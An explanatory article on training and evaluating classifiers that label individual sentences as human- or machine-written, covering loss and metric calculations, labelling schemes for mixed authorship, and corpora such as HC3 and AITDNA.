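# Detecting machine-written sentences with trained classifiers: data, labels and reliability

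## The task and how a classifier is trained for it

A sentence-level detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote each sentence of a text. For example, a student might write 17 sentences of a 20-sentence essay and paste the other three, sentences 7, 8 and 15, from a chat model. Her teacher wants to know which sentences came from the model, but many detectors give only a single score for the whole text. Labeling this essay either human-written or machine-written would be wrong for some of its sentences. Researchers call a text that mixes human-written and machine-written sentences a hybrid document.

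*SenFlow* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a document as a sequence of $N$ sentences, $D = (s_1, \ldots, s_N)$. The detector must output a sequence of labels $(y_1, \ldots, y_N)$, where $y_i = 0$ means that sentence $i$ is human-written and $y_i = 1$ that it is machine-written. The student's essay has 20 sentences, and the correct labelling has a 1 in positions 7, 8 and 15 and a 0 everywhere else. There are $2^{20}$ possible labellings, a little over a million, compared with two possible verdicts on the whole essay. The label depends on where a sentence came from and not on its style, so a stiff, formulaic sentence that the student wrote herself is still a 0.

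### Three versions of the task

The label 1 can mean different things, and *SeqXGPT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three versions of the task. In the particular-model version, every machine-written sentence comes from one generator (the language model that produced the text) that the detector's builders know in advance, so the detector has to tell, for example, GPT-2's sentences from human ones. The mixed-model version allows several generators and labels a sentence from any of them 1. The multiclass version replaces the 1 with the generator's name. Wang and colleagues built the data for all three by selecting and relabelling text from one pool of documents, which contains sentences from five generators.

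The teacher's question is the mixed-model one, because she does not know which chat model the student used, and it hardly matters for marking the essay. It matters more to someone who wants to trace a run of fake reviews to its source, which has become much easier for long texts. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) simply asked current chat models which company's model had written a given story, news article or op-ed. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of the texts from each of eight other developers. For instance, it usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. These were whole texts, and a single sentence provides far less evidence.

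### Training the classifier

The standard detector is a fine-tuned classifier, which is a language model trained first on a large body of ordinary text and then on labelled examples to output a class. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a typical recipe to train one of the first ChatGPT detectors.

Training starts with labelled sentences. For the HC3 corpus, Guo and colleagues collected answers to the same questions from people and from ChatGPT, and labelled the human answers 0 and the ChatGPT answers 1. They split the answers into sentences with NLTK, a common language-processing toolkit, and gave each sentence the label of its answer. A splitter that mistakes the full stop in "Dr." for the end of a sentence produces two fragments, and both go into training as if they were sentences. Splitting is still worthwhile, because a classifier trained only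 on whole answers did much worse on single sentences.

Next, a tokenizer splits each sentence into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, and puts a special marker at the start of the sequence. A hundred tokens are roughly seventy English words.

The tokens then go into a pretrained encoder, which converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the tokens to its left and right. Guo and colleagues used RoBERTa, which Facebook's researchers released in 2019. The smaller version of RoBERTa produces vectors of 768 numbers. RoBERTa was originally trained to fill in hidden words across a very large collection of text, so its vectors contain a good deal of information about grammar, wording and subject before the detection training begins.

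On top of the encoder sits a classification layer. In its simplest form it takes the vector $h$ that belongs to the start marker, multiplies it by a list of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1:

$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The number $p$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the sentence is machine-written. Training consists of comparing $p$ with the true label $y$ and changing the weights so that the two move closer together. The cross-entropy loss measures the gap:

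$$L = -\left[\, y \ln p + (1 - y) \ln (1 - p) \,\right]$$

Since $y$ is either 0 or 1, only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given sentence. If $z$ is 1.386, then $p$ is 0.8. The loss is then $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ if the sentence came from ChatGPT and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$, about seven times as much, if a person wrote it. A more confident mistake has a higher loss, such as 4.61 for a human-written sentence with $p = 0.99$. The slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $p - y$, which is $-0.2$ for the ChatGPT sentence and $+0.8$ for the human one, so the mistake has four times as much effect on the weights, in the opposite direction. If the update lowers $z$ for the human sentence from 1.386 to 1.2, $p$ falls to 0.77 and the loss to 1.46.

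An optimizer repeatedly adjusts the weights as it works through the whole training set. It changes all of the encoder's roughly 125 million weights as well as the classification layer, which distinguishes fine-tuning from training only an added layer. Guo and colleagues averaged the loss over batches of 32 examples, set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to 0.00005, and went through the English data once.

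The number of training examples a classifier needs depends on the generator's settings. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, trained RoBERTa to tell GPT-2's product reviews from human ones. To reach 90% accuracy, the classifier needed 15,000 examples when GPT-2 chose each word from a fixed number of the most likely candidates, and 200,000 when GPT-2 could choose from its whole vocabulary. Limiting the choice makes a generator overuse common words, which a classifier can learn to detect from fewer examples.

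The builders must then test the classifier on text not used in training. Luo and colleagues divided each of their four datasets of 4,000 documents into 2,800 for training, 600 for validation (choosing settings along the way) and 600 for the final test. They kept all the sentences of a document in the same part. Splitting by sentence would put some sentences of a news report in training and their neighbours in the test, and the classifier could then label the test sentences by recognising a shared name or topic.

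Finally, the classifier needs a threshold. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes any detector as a function that scores a text, with a threshold $\delta$ at or above which the text counts as machine-written. When the score is a probability, the usual default is 0.5, but training doesn't require that value. Some tools use several thresholds. The verification tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) puts each sentence into one of four bands, from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated".

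### Counting the errors

Luo and colleagues present a ten-sentence news report about a court hearing after a fatal car crash. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese language model, wrote sentences 5, 8 and 9, and a journalist wrote the rest. Sentence 5 reads: "During the hearing, the court heard details of the fatal collision." SenDetEX, a trained sentence-level detector from 2025, labelled sentences 2, 5, 6 and 8 as machine-written. It correctly identified sentences 5 and 8, missed sentence 9, and wrongly labelled sentences 2 and 6, which the journalist wrote.

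| True origin | Labelled machine-written | Labelled human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 2 (sentences 5, 8) | 1 (sentence 9) | 3 |
| Human-written | 2 (sentences 2, 6) | 5 (sentences 1, 3, 4, 7, 10) | 7 |

Precision, the share of flagged sentences that are machine-written, is 2 of 4, or 0.50. Recall, the share of machine-written sentences that the detector flagged, is 2 of 3, or 0.67. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and comes to 0.57. The same calculation for the human-written class gives a precision of 5/6, a recall of 5/7 and an F1 of 0.77. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.67.

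The false positive rate is the share of human-written sentences that the detector flagged, here 2 of 7, or 0.29. This rate matters to honest students because even at 5% per sentence, a twenty-sentence essay they wrote themselves would have one sentence flagged on average.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 7 out of 10 in this example. A detector that labelled every sentence human-written would have the same accuracy, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.41 because its F1 on the machine-written class would be zero. Sentence-level studies tend to prefer macro-F1 for this reason.

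All of these numbers depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose SenDetEX had given the three machine-written sentences scores of 0.91, 0.74 and 0.38, and the seven human-written ones 0.80, 0.62, 0.45, 0.20, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05. There are 21 pairs of one machine-written and one human-written sentence. The machine-written sentence scores higher in 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81.

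Users can't tell from a good AUROC how many errors to expect at the threshold they use. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese text, therefore also reports accuracy and F1 at the threshold that flags 5% of human-written texts. For locating the switches between human and machine text, it adds Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

These ten sentences illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence of how well SenDetEX performs. Its macro-F1 averages 0.92 over the four test sets. Luo and colleagues chose the document to showcase their own detector, SenFlow, which labels all ten sentences correctly.

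### Detectors that need no labelled examples

A zero-shot detector dispenses with the training just described. It computes a statistic from an existing language model and compares it with a threshold, and only the threshold may need a few labelled examples. The best-known statistic is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

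where $p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the four words of "The results were clear" the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is $0.001^{-1/4}$, or 5.6. Change the last word to "soggy", with a probability of 0.0001, and the perplexity jumps to 31.6. In a twenty-word text the same change of one word would raise it by a factor of only 1.4.

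Generators tend to pick probable words, so their text should have low perplexity. Guo and colleagues confirmed this for ChatGPT, using a small GPT-2 model to measure perplexity. ChatGPT's sentences clustered at low values, while human-written ones had a long tail of high values. But this difference between the groups is not enough to classify individual sentences. Wang and colleagues measured single sentences with GPT-2 and found that the human and machine distributions overlapped heavily.

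On single sentences in the benchmark of Luo and colleagues, the zero-shot detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars reached average macro-F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.67, while four trained detectors scored between 0.78 and 0.94. The trained detectors had an advantage because they were trained on the same two generators and two kinds of text used in the test. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) notes that fine-tuned classifiers do exceptionally well under this condition. Luo and colleagues also removed documents whose perplexity had moved more than 15 points from the original. The documents' average perplexity is between 8 and 10, so this filter can only have removed extreme cases and probably did little to handicap the zero-shot methods.

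A newer alternative is to ask a chat model whether a text is machine-written. Desai and colleagues found that this now works as well as a specialised product on whole documents, which averaged 751 words. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts.

Language models, at least somewhat older and smaller ones, can do poorly at finding individual machine-written sentences. For OpAI-Bench, Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite a growing share of the sentences in student essays and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find the rewritten ones. Its F1 on those sentences was 0.22 when they made up 15% of the essay and 0.78 when they made up all of it. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because false positives are impossible when every sentence is labelled machine-written.

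### From GPT-2 to the 2026 benchmarks

In 2019, OpenAI released a detector along with the largest version of its language model GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and had been withheld for months over fears of misuse. The detector came in two sizes of RoBERTa, fine-tuned to distinguish GPT-2's output from WebText, the collection of web pages on which GPT-2 was trained. Its detection rate was about 95%, which OpenAI judged "not high enough accuracy for standalone detection". OpenAI advised combining it with metadata, human judgment and public education. Earlier that year, it had estimated that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

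Jawahar and colleagues describe two findings from this work that shaped later detectors. A classifier trained on the output of the largest GPT-2 also worked on output from the smaller versions, but classifiers trained on the smaller versions' output did poorly on the largest. RoBERTa beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equal size at detecting GPT-2's text, perhaps because it reads a sentence in both directions. Other researchers, working with a news-writing model called GROVER, had concluded that the best detector of a generator is the generator itself.

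ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Guo and colleagues had detectors for it by January 2023. In October 2023, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark for single sentences, in which the newest generator was GPT-3.5-turbo. The generators have since changed completely. Luo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. Bsharat and colleagues trained detectors on text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash and reserved Qwen3-8B for testing. Yang and colleagues used six generators, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The classifiers have changed much less. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) compares detectors built on RoBERTa and four other pretrained encoders, all released between 2018 and 2021.

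## What it means to label a sentence machine-written

A sentence's label records whether a person or a machine wrote it, even when the wording gives no clue. In *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2023) give an example of two answers that nobody can tell apart. Asked when the United States celebrates its independence, a person wrote "Independence Day is annually celebrated on July 4th." and a language model wrote "The Independence Day of the United States is celebrated on July 4th." The person's sentence is labeled 0 and the model's is labeled 1. If both had written the same sentence, the training set would contain it twice, with opposite labels.

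More training doesn't help with such a conflict. Suppose a sentence occurs 100 times in the training data, 70 times from a chat model and 30 times from people. The cross-entropy loss on these copies is lowest when the classifier outputs $p = 0.7$, and even then it averages 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier classifies all 100 copies as machine-written and is wrong about 30 of them.

Nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether a machine wrote it, so the people who build a training set have to know how each sentence was written. To be sure, they usually generate the machine-written text themselves, in one of five ways.

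### Five ways to make the labels

The easiest method, used in HC3, gives every sentence the label of the answer it came from. This treats everything in a model's answer as the model's own work, including greetings, quotations and the repeated question.

A builder can make hybrid documents by giving a model part of a human text and asking for the rest. *LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this for one portion of MixSet, a collection of 3,600 texts of mixed authorship, by giving the model a third of an email, news report or review to complete. Sentences before the cut are then human-written and sentences after it machine-written, which assumes that authorship changes only once. In real co-writing, it changes more often. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) compared several datasets with texts that people had written together with a model.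 Those texts switched between human and machine 23 times on average, compared with 2.75 times in a dataset made of long alternating passages.

A third method is to delete sentences from a human text and have a model fill the gaps, so that the machine-written sentences have human-written text on both sides. SenDetEX comes with data of this kind. To reproduce that data, Dycke and colleagues followed the published procedure and had the model try up to ten times, until the new text had a lower perplexity than the original. The machine-written sentences were therefore partly selected for low perplexity, so a detector that relies on perplexity will probably score better on such data than on ordinary chat output.

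Dataset builders can also have a model rewrite chosen sentences, as Bsharat and colleagues did with student essays. The rewritten sentence is labeled 1, for machine-written, even though the student supplied its meaning. Sometimes the model changes nothing. Dycke and colleagues found texts in the MixSet and DetectRL benchmarks that are labeled machine-written although none of their tokens came from a model.

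The most expensive method is to log real writing sessions. For their dataset AITDNA, Dycke and colleagues had 99 people write in an editor with a built-in language model. Each person wrote one text alone and three with the model, which could continue the text or revise a selected passage. The editor recorded every insertion, deletion and prompt. About half of the tokens in the texts came from a model. The texts average 459 words and 23 switches between human and machine writing, so a run from one source averages about 19 words. That is roughly the length of a sentence, so many sentences must contain both human and machine text.

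Such sentences need a rule. Dycke and colleagues label each token as human, AI or mixed, where "mixed" covers, for example, a person's word that the model corrected. A sentence $s$ of $n$ tokens then has the AI ratio

$$\mathrm{ar}(s) = \frac{\text{number of AI tokens in } s}{n}$$

and counts as machine-written if $\mathrm{ar}(s) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Take a sentence of twelve words, treating each word as one token. The model wrote five of them and corrected three, and the other four are the writer's own. The ratio is 5/12, or 0.42, so the sentence is human-written at $\tau = 0.5$ and machine-written at $\tau = 0.4$. The formula leaves corrected words out of the count. Including them would raise the ratio to 0.67 and make the sentence machine-written at either threshold.

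The log records who typed what, but $\tau$ still has to be chosen, and the choice can change the results substantially. When Dycke and colleagues applied the same rule to whole documents and varied $\tau$ between 0.1 and 0.5, the same detector's F1 score changed by 0.07 on AITDNA and by up to 0.8 on SenDetEX's data.

### Hard cases

If sentences are labelled by origin, "Thank you for your question" is machine-written whenever a chat model produces it. Few readers would accept the phrase as evidence of a model, since lecturers and shop assistants use it every day. Zhang and colleagues treat a similar phrase, "Let me know if you have any other questions", as noise that makes detectors worse, and they removed conversational openers from MixSet. Abassy, Elozeiri and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-DetectAIve*, deleted "Sure!" and similar phrases because people delete them before using a text, and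 because a phrase that occurs in only one class could make a detector perform worse on other data. By removing these phrases, both teams avoided having to decide how to label them.

An alternative is the notion that Dycke and colleagues call membership-based, under which a passage counts as human if its word sequences occur in a reference collection of human text, whoever typed it. "Thank you for your question" is then labelled human, and so is a famous quotation. If a chat model's answer on the Gettysburg Address contains "government of the people, by the people, for the people", Lincoln's words are labelled machine-written when the label is inherited from the answer or based on a log of who typed them. Most readers would prefer the membership rule in this case. They might not like that it can also label a person's original sentence machine-written because its word sequences aren't in the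 collection. In their experiments, Dycke and colleagues matched pairs of neighbouring words against the human-only texts in AITDNA. Those texts are therefore fully human by construction, while the labels on the rest depend on a small reference collection.

Readers disagree more about a human sentence that a model has polished. Suppose a student writes "The experiment were done two times for be sure" and the model returns "We ran the experiment twice to be sure." Most of the words are now the model's, but the observation is still the student's. In a dataset of rewritten sentences, this sentence is labeled 1. A version in which the model only changed "were" to "was" would also be labeled 1, though it would stay a 0 if the label came from a log with $\tau = 0.5$. Zhang and colleagues counted revised text in general as machine-written in some experiments and as a separate class in others. Abassy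 and colleagues point out that academic publishing typically accepts polishing, while schools typically prohibit it. A teacher and an editor could therefore agree on what happened to the sentence and still want opposite labels.

When a person corrects a machine-written sentence, keeping the label 1 (machine-written) seems right if she fixed a comma and wrong if she rebuilt the sentence. Zhang and colleagues point out that a student may change a few words of a chat model's homework to escape detection, which is a practical reason for keeping the 1 in some settings. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a review of experiments on edited text, concludes that editing moves a text towards the editor's style but leaves it measurably machine-like. The label therefore depends on whether one decides to measure the shift in style or the remaining likeness to machine text.

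If a researcher writes a paragraph in Polish and a model translates it into English, the claims are hers but the English wording is the model's. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) notes that some researchers want the term "AI-generated text" to include machine translation. Every sentence would be labeled machine-written, whether the labels were inherited or taken from logs. A language teacher marking the English would agree with that label, but it would be of little use to a journal editor who wants to know who did the research.

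### Treating short machine-written texts as unlabelled

Tian and colleagues respond to the Independence Day problem by trusting the "machine-written" label less when a text is short. They use positive-unlabelled learning, a method for data in which one class is reliably labelled and the rest is unlabelled. They treat human-written text as the reliable, "positive" class and short machine-written texts as unlabelled, because some of them could just as easily have been written by a person.

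Ordinary training minimises the average loss over both classes,

$$R = \pi R_P^{+} + (1 - \pi) R_N^{-}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of human texts, $R_P^{+}$ is the average loss on human texts when "human" is the right answer, and $R_N^{-}$ is the average loss on machine texts when "machine" is the right answer. With an unsorted pile nobody can measure $R_N^{-}$ directly. But if a share $\pi$ of the pile is human-like, the loss from treating the whole pile as machine text is $R_U^{-} = \pi R_P^{-} + (1-\pi) R_N^{-}$, where $R_P^{-}$ is the loss from treating human texts as machine text. Solving for the last term and substituting gives

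$$R_{PU} = \pi R_P^{+} + R_U^{-} - \pi R_P^{-}$$

Suppose $\pi = 0.4$, human texts have an average loss of 0.25 when treated as human and 1.50 when treated as machine, and the pile has an average loss of 0.70 when treated as machine. Then $R_{PU} = 0.10 + 0.70 - 0.60 = 0.20$. The subtraction removes the 0.60 that the human-like texts are expected to add to the pile's loss, so the classifier is penalized less for calling them human. If the pile's loss fell to 0.50, the last two terms would sum to $-0.10$, and a flexible classifier could keep lowering its loss by overfitting. The non-negative version of the method replaces a negative difference with zero.

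The new element in Tian and colleagues' loss is that $\pi$ depends on the length of the text. They imagine a reader whose confidence that a text is human starts at 1. In a text of $l$ tokens, each token has a small probability $p$ of being clearly human, in which case confidence rises by $1/l$. Otherwise it falls by $1/l$, and it always stays between 0 and 1. The expected confidence at the end is the prior:

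$$\tilde{\pi}(l) = 2p - \frac{p}{l}\left(1 + \sum_{n=1}^{l-1} k_n\right)$$

Here $k_n$ is the probability that a text of $n$ tokens ends at full confidence. With $p = 0.2$, the value they chose, the prior is 0.20 for a single token, 0.34 for five tokens, 0.37 for ten and 0.39 for 25, and it levels off at 0.40. They add the resulting loss to the ordinary one with a weight of 0.4.

Oddly, a lower $\pi$ for short texts assumes that a smaller share of them is human-like, whereas the Independence Day example suggests that short texts are the most likely to be human-like. This hardly matters in practice, because HC3's sentences average 25 tokens, and at that length the prior has almost reached its limit.

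Tian and colleagues also randomly delete sentences from the training answers, so that the classifier trains on texts of many lengths. They trained RoBERTa on whole HC3 answers and tested it on whole answers and single sentences. They ran each setting three times. The table gives the mean F1 and, for sentences, the spread between runs.

| Training method | Whole answers | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
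| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.974 | 0.586 ± 0.105 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, skipping short texts | 0.982 | 0.624 ± 0.056 |
| New loss only | 0.975 | 0.453 ± 0.088 |
| Sentence deletion only | 0.964 | 0.828 ± 0.028 |
| New loss and sentence deletion | 0.984 | 0.853 ± 0.018 |

Nearly all of the improvement on sentences comes from deletion, which doesn't change the inherited labels. The new loss adds another 0.025, about as much as the runs differ, though it also undoes the harm that deletion does on whole answers. A constant prior reached 0.835 on sentences, so making the prior depend on length adds little. Skipping short texts helped slightly, as it should if their labels are unreliable, but with three runs and a spread of 0.105 this is weak evidence. The experiment mainly confirms Guo and colleagues' finding that a classifier needs short texts in its training data.

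### Human text written after November 2022

Label noise also affects the human-written class. Text collected from the web before ChatGPT's release is almost certainly human-written, but later text published under a person's name may contain a chat model's sentences. People often use these models to edit their own writing. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million conversations in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to change the user's own text. *GPT Editors, Not Authors* (DeHaan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes of style within academic preprints and concluded that researchers use models to edit passages rather than write them.

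Labels can be unreliable even when the writing is supervised. Participants in the AITDNA sessions produced 452 texts, and Dycke and colleagues discarded 90, mainly because someone had pasted in more than 60 characters from outside the editor. Pasted text need not come from a chat model, and they call their filter overly selective, but without it they couldn't have been confident in the labels.

Machine-written sentences mislabelled as human train the classifier to make the same mistake, and in testing they make correct detections count as false positives. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written sentences and catches 80% of machine-written ones. If 5% of the test set's "human" sentences actually came from a model, the measured false positive rate is $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.80$, or about 5%, which is five times the true rate.

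Zhang et al. and Thai et al. took their human texts from collections made before chat models spread, such as the Enron emails. The drawback is that the human examples become more dated each year relative to the machine-written ones.

### Replacing the two-way label

One way to handle the hard cases is to add classes. Abassy and colleagues use four: human-written, machine-generated, machine-written and then machine-humanized, and human-written and then machine-polished. They humanized machine texts with prompts such as "Rephrase this text to be easy to understand and personable" and polished human texts with prompts such as "Paraphrase the provided text." These operations are nearly the same, and the class depends on whether a person or a model wrote the input. Their best detector still reached a macro-F1 of 0.96 on the kinds of text it had seen in training, but its accuracy was 60% on MixSet,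 which contains unfamiliar generators and subjects.

None of these classes covers machine text that a person has corrected. *Unibuc* (2026) describes the PAN 2025 shared task, a public contest with six classes. One is for text that a machine wrote and a person then edited, and another, called "deeply-mixed", is for interwoven passages. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) treats the creator and the editor of a text as separate roles that each leave their own traces.

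Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, define four classes by what the model was allowed to do: make light corrections, reorganise the text, write everything from a short opening, or do nothing. They assign the class from the prompt, not from the resulting text. As a check, they measured how many characters the model had changed and looked for a cut-off between light and heavy involvement. With GPT-4o, a cut-off at a normalised distance of 0.233 put 95% of the lightly edited news texts on the correct side, but for five-sentence stories the cut-off had to be 0.605. A change of 0.4 would suggest heavy involvement in a news report and light involvement in a story, so the classes don't correspond to a fixed amount of editing.

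Thai and colleagues distinguish heterogeneous text, in which each segment has one author, from homogeneous text, in which a model has reworked a person's writing throughout. They argue that sentence-level detection is ill-posed for homogeneous text because both the person and the model contributed to every sentence. Their detector, EditLens, estimates how much a model has changed a whole text, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of assigning classes or labelling sentences.

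To make the training targets, Thai and colleagues had models edit human texts with 303 different prompts, from "Fix any mistakes" to requests for a complete rewrite. They converted each original and its edited version into vectors and computed the cosine distance $s$ between the two. Distances up to 0.03 count as fully human, because such edits are tiny, and distances of 0.15 or more count as fully AI. In between, the target is

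$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - 0.03}{0.15 - 0.03}$$

so a distance of 0.09 becomes 0.5. Thai and colleagues chose the lower limit by inspecting examples and the upper one because it best separated heavily edited texts from fully generated ones. Three experienced annotators, asked which of two edited versions contained more AI editing, agreed moderately well with the distance and with each other (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.67).

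At test time, EditLens takes only the edited text as input. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with a macro-F1 of 0.90, against 0.73 for GPTZero, the best competitor. The test texts came from the same pipeline as the training texts, and three of the four researchers work at Pangram Labs, which has since based version 3.0 of its commercial detector on the method. On text from a generator not used in training, the macro-F1 was 0.85. EditLens was not trained on human editing, but the score it gives a text fell by 0.33 on average when experts revised machine-written texts.

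A continuous score doesn't solve the problem that identical texts can be produced in different ways. Thai and colleagues show that the best possible prediction is the average change over all the originals that could have led to the text. If the Independence Day sentence came unchanged from a person half of the time and from a complete rewrite the other half, its best score is 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. Zhao and colleagues raise a related objection, that the degree of AI involvement is a fact about how someone wrote the text and a detector's output can't recover it directly. This objection also applies to their own four classes.

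A single number also doesn't show where the editing happened, so *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) returns to labelling small units. It aligns each edited text with its original and marks every word as kept, substituted or inserted. A kept word scores 0, an inserted word scores 1, and a substitute scores between 0 and 1 depending on how much its meaning in context differs from that of the word it replaced. The overall magnitude is $S = QM$, where $Q$ is the share of affected words and $M$ is their average score. In a 20-word sentence, ten light substitutions of 0.2 each give $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, and two inserted words give $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. The magnitudes are equal, although the first editor polished half of the sentence and the second added something new. Deleted words get no label, so the scheme does not record when a model cuts a qualification out of a sentence.

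All of these proposals measure what a model did, but Dycke and colleagues argue that users often care about what it was allowed to do, which datasets tend not to specify. They describe seven notions of AI-generated text. Four concern whole documents, boundaries between passages, individual sentences, and membership in a body of human text. A fifth compares a text with its supposed author's other writing. The remaining two also label sentences, but add a policy on what the model may do. A machine-written sentence counts under the intent-based notion only if the prompt behind it broke the policy, for example by asking for more than language polishing, and under the content-based notion only if the sentence itself broke the policy, for example by supplying a key argument.

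People can apply these policies consistently when they see the prompts, but detectors can't. Two annotators judging 70 sentences had an alpha of 0.88 for intent and 0.80 for content. On AITDNA's sentences, with $\tau = 0.5$, the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram had F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.85 for origin, but flagged 18% and 34% of the human-written sentences. Their F1 scores for intent were only about 0.25. The eight open detectors had F1 scores of about 0.69 for origin, but only because they called nearly every sentence machine-written.

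The drop on intent is expected, since the commercial detectors flag both permitted and forbidden machine-written sentences. A polished sentence and a newly generated one can have the same wording, in which case only the prompt distinguishes them.

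## Choosing the training corpus

A classifier learns only how the human and machine-written sentences in its training data differ, so its results depend on the subject and genre of both. Suppose that 8% of a chat model's sentences are plain definitions, such as "Inflation is a sustained rise in the general level of prices." If the human sentences come from online forums, where perhaps 1% are definitions, a classifier trained on equal numbers of both should give a definition a probability of 8/(8 + 1), or 0.89, of being machine-written. If they come from an encyclopedia, where perhaps 6% are definitions, the probability is 8/(8 + 6), or 0.57. The classifier trained on forums would therefore be more likely to mistake the work of a student who writes like an encyclopedia for machine writing.

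A more varied corpus reduces this problem but probably can't remove it. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) found that machine-written texts resemble each other more than human-written texts do. A corpus can therefore cover the machine style fairly well but only some of the human styles, and a two-class classifier may label text in a missing human style as machine-written. The paper instead proposes learning what machine-written text looks like and treating everything else as human. Unusual human writing is then classified correctly, but a person who writes like a chat model still gets flagged.

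### The HC3 corpus

HC3, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, was the first large corpus built for detecting text from a particular chat model. Guo and colleagues released it in January 2023. They couldn't afford to commission answers from experts, so they took the human answers from existing question-and-answer datasets and Wikipedia. The English part has 24,322 questions in five subject areas.

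| Subject area | Source of the human answers | Human answers | ChatGPT answers | Average words, human | Average words, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday explanations | Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum | 51,336 | 16,660 | 134 | 195 |
| General knowledge | WikiQA | 1,187 | 3,561 | 35 | 132 |
| Computer science | Wikipedia | 842 | 842 | 229 | 208 |
| Medicine | Medical Dialog dataset | 1,248 | 1,337 | 93 | 210 |
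| Finance | FiQA (investment posts on Stack Exchange) | 3,933 | 4,503 | 202 | 226 |

ChatGPT was then available only through a website, so Guo and colleagues used automation tools to enter the questions there. They started a new conversation for each question so that earlier answers wouldn't influence later ones. They added "Explain like I'm five" to the Reddit questions, and turned Wikipedia entries into questions of the form "Please explain what is" followed by the concept. They collected only one answer to most questions, because repeated answers differed little. The Chinese part of the corpus has 12,853 questions and also covers law and psychology.

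Asking people and ChatGPT the same questions only partly controls for subject. Reddit supplies 88% of the human answers but 62% of ChatGPT's, so a classifier can gain a little by guessing "human" for any answer that seems to respond to a Reddit question. The two styles also differ widely. Volunteers who browsed the corpus described ChatGPT's answers as organised, neutral and formal, while people digressed, joked and wrote "LOL" and "TL;DR". When shown one answer at a time, eight volunteers who often used ChatGPT recognised 81% of its answers, and nine who had never heard of it recognised 48%.

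Guo and colleagues built three training sets, containing whole answers, single sentences or both, and made a raw and a filtered version of each. They filtered the data by deleting every sentence that contained a telltale phrase, such as "AI assistant" or "I'm sorry to hear that" for ChatGPT and "Hmm", "Nope" or "My view is" for people. The table gives the F1 scores of the English RoBERTa classifiers on raw test data.

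| Training data | Tested on whole answers | Tested on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers, raw | 0.998 | 0.819 |
| Sentences, raw | 0.994 | 0.984 |
| Both, raw | 0.994 | 0.983 |
| Whole answers, filtered | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| Sentences, filtered | 0.970 | 0.972 |
| Both, filtered | 0.963 | 0.964 |

Classifiers trained on sentences do almost as well on whole answers as those trained on whole answers, but classifiers trained on whole answers do much worse on sentences. The Chinese classifiers follow the same pattern, scoring 0.836 on sentences after training on whole answers and 0.958 after training on sentences.

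Filtering out telltale phrases helped the classifier trained on whole answers, perhaps because a classifier that can label a whole answer from one phrase, such as "I'm sorry to hear that", learns little from the rest. The classifier trained on sentences did slightly worse on the raw test after filtering, because its training data no longer contained phrases that occur there. On filtered test sentences, it scored about 0.98 whether it was trained on raw or filtered data, so HC3's sentences are easy to classify even without telltale phrases.

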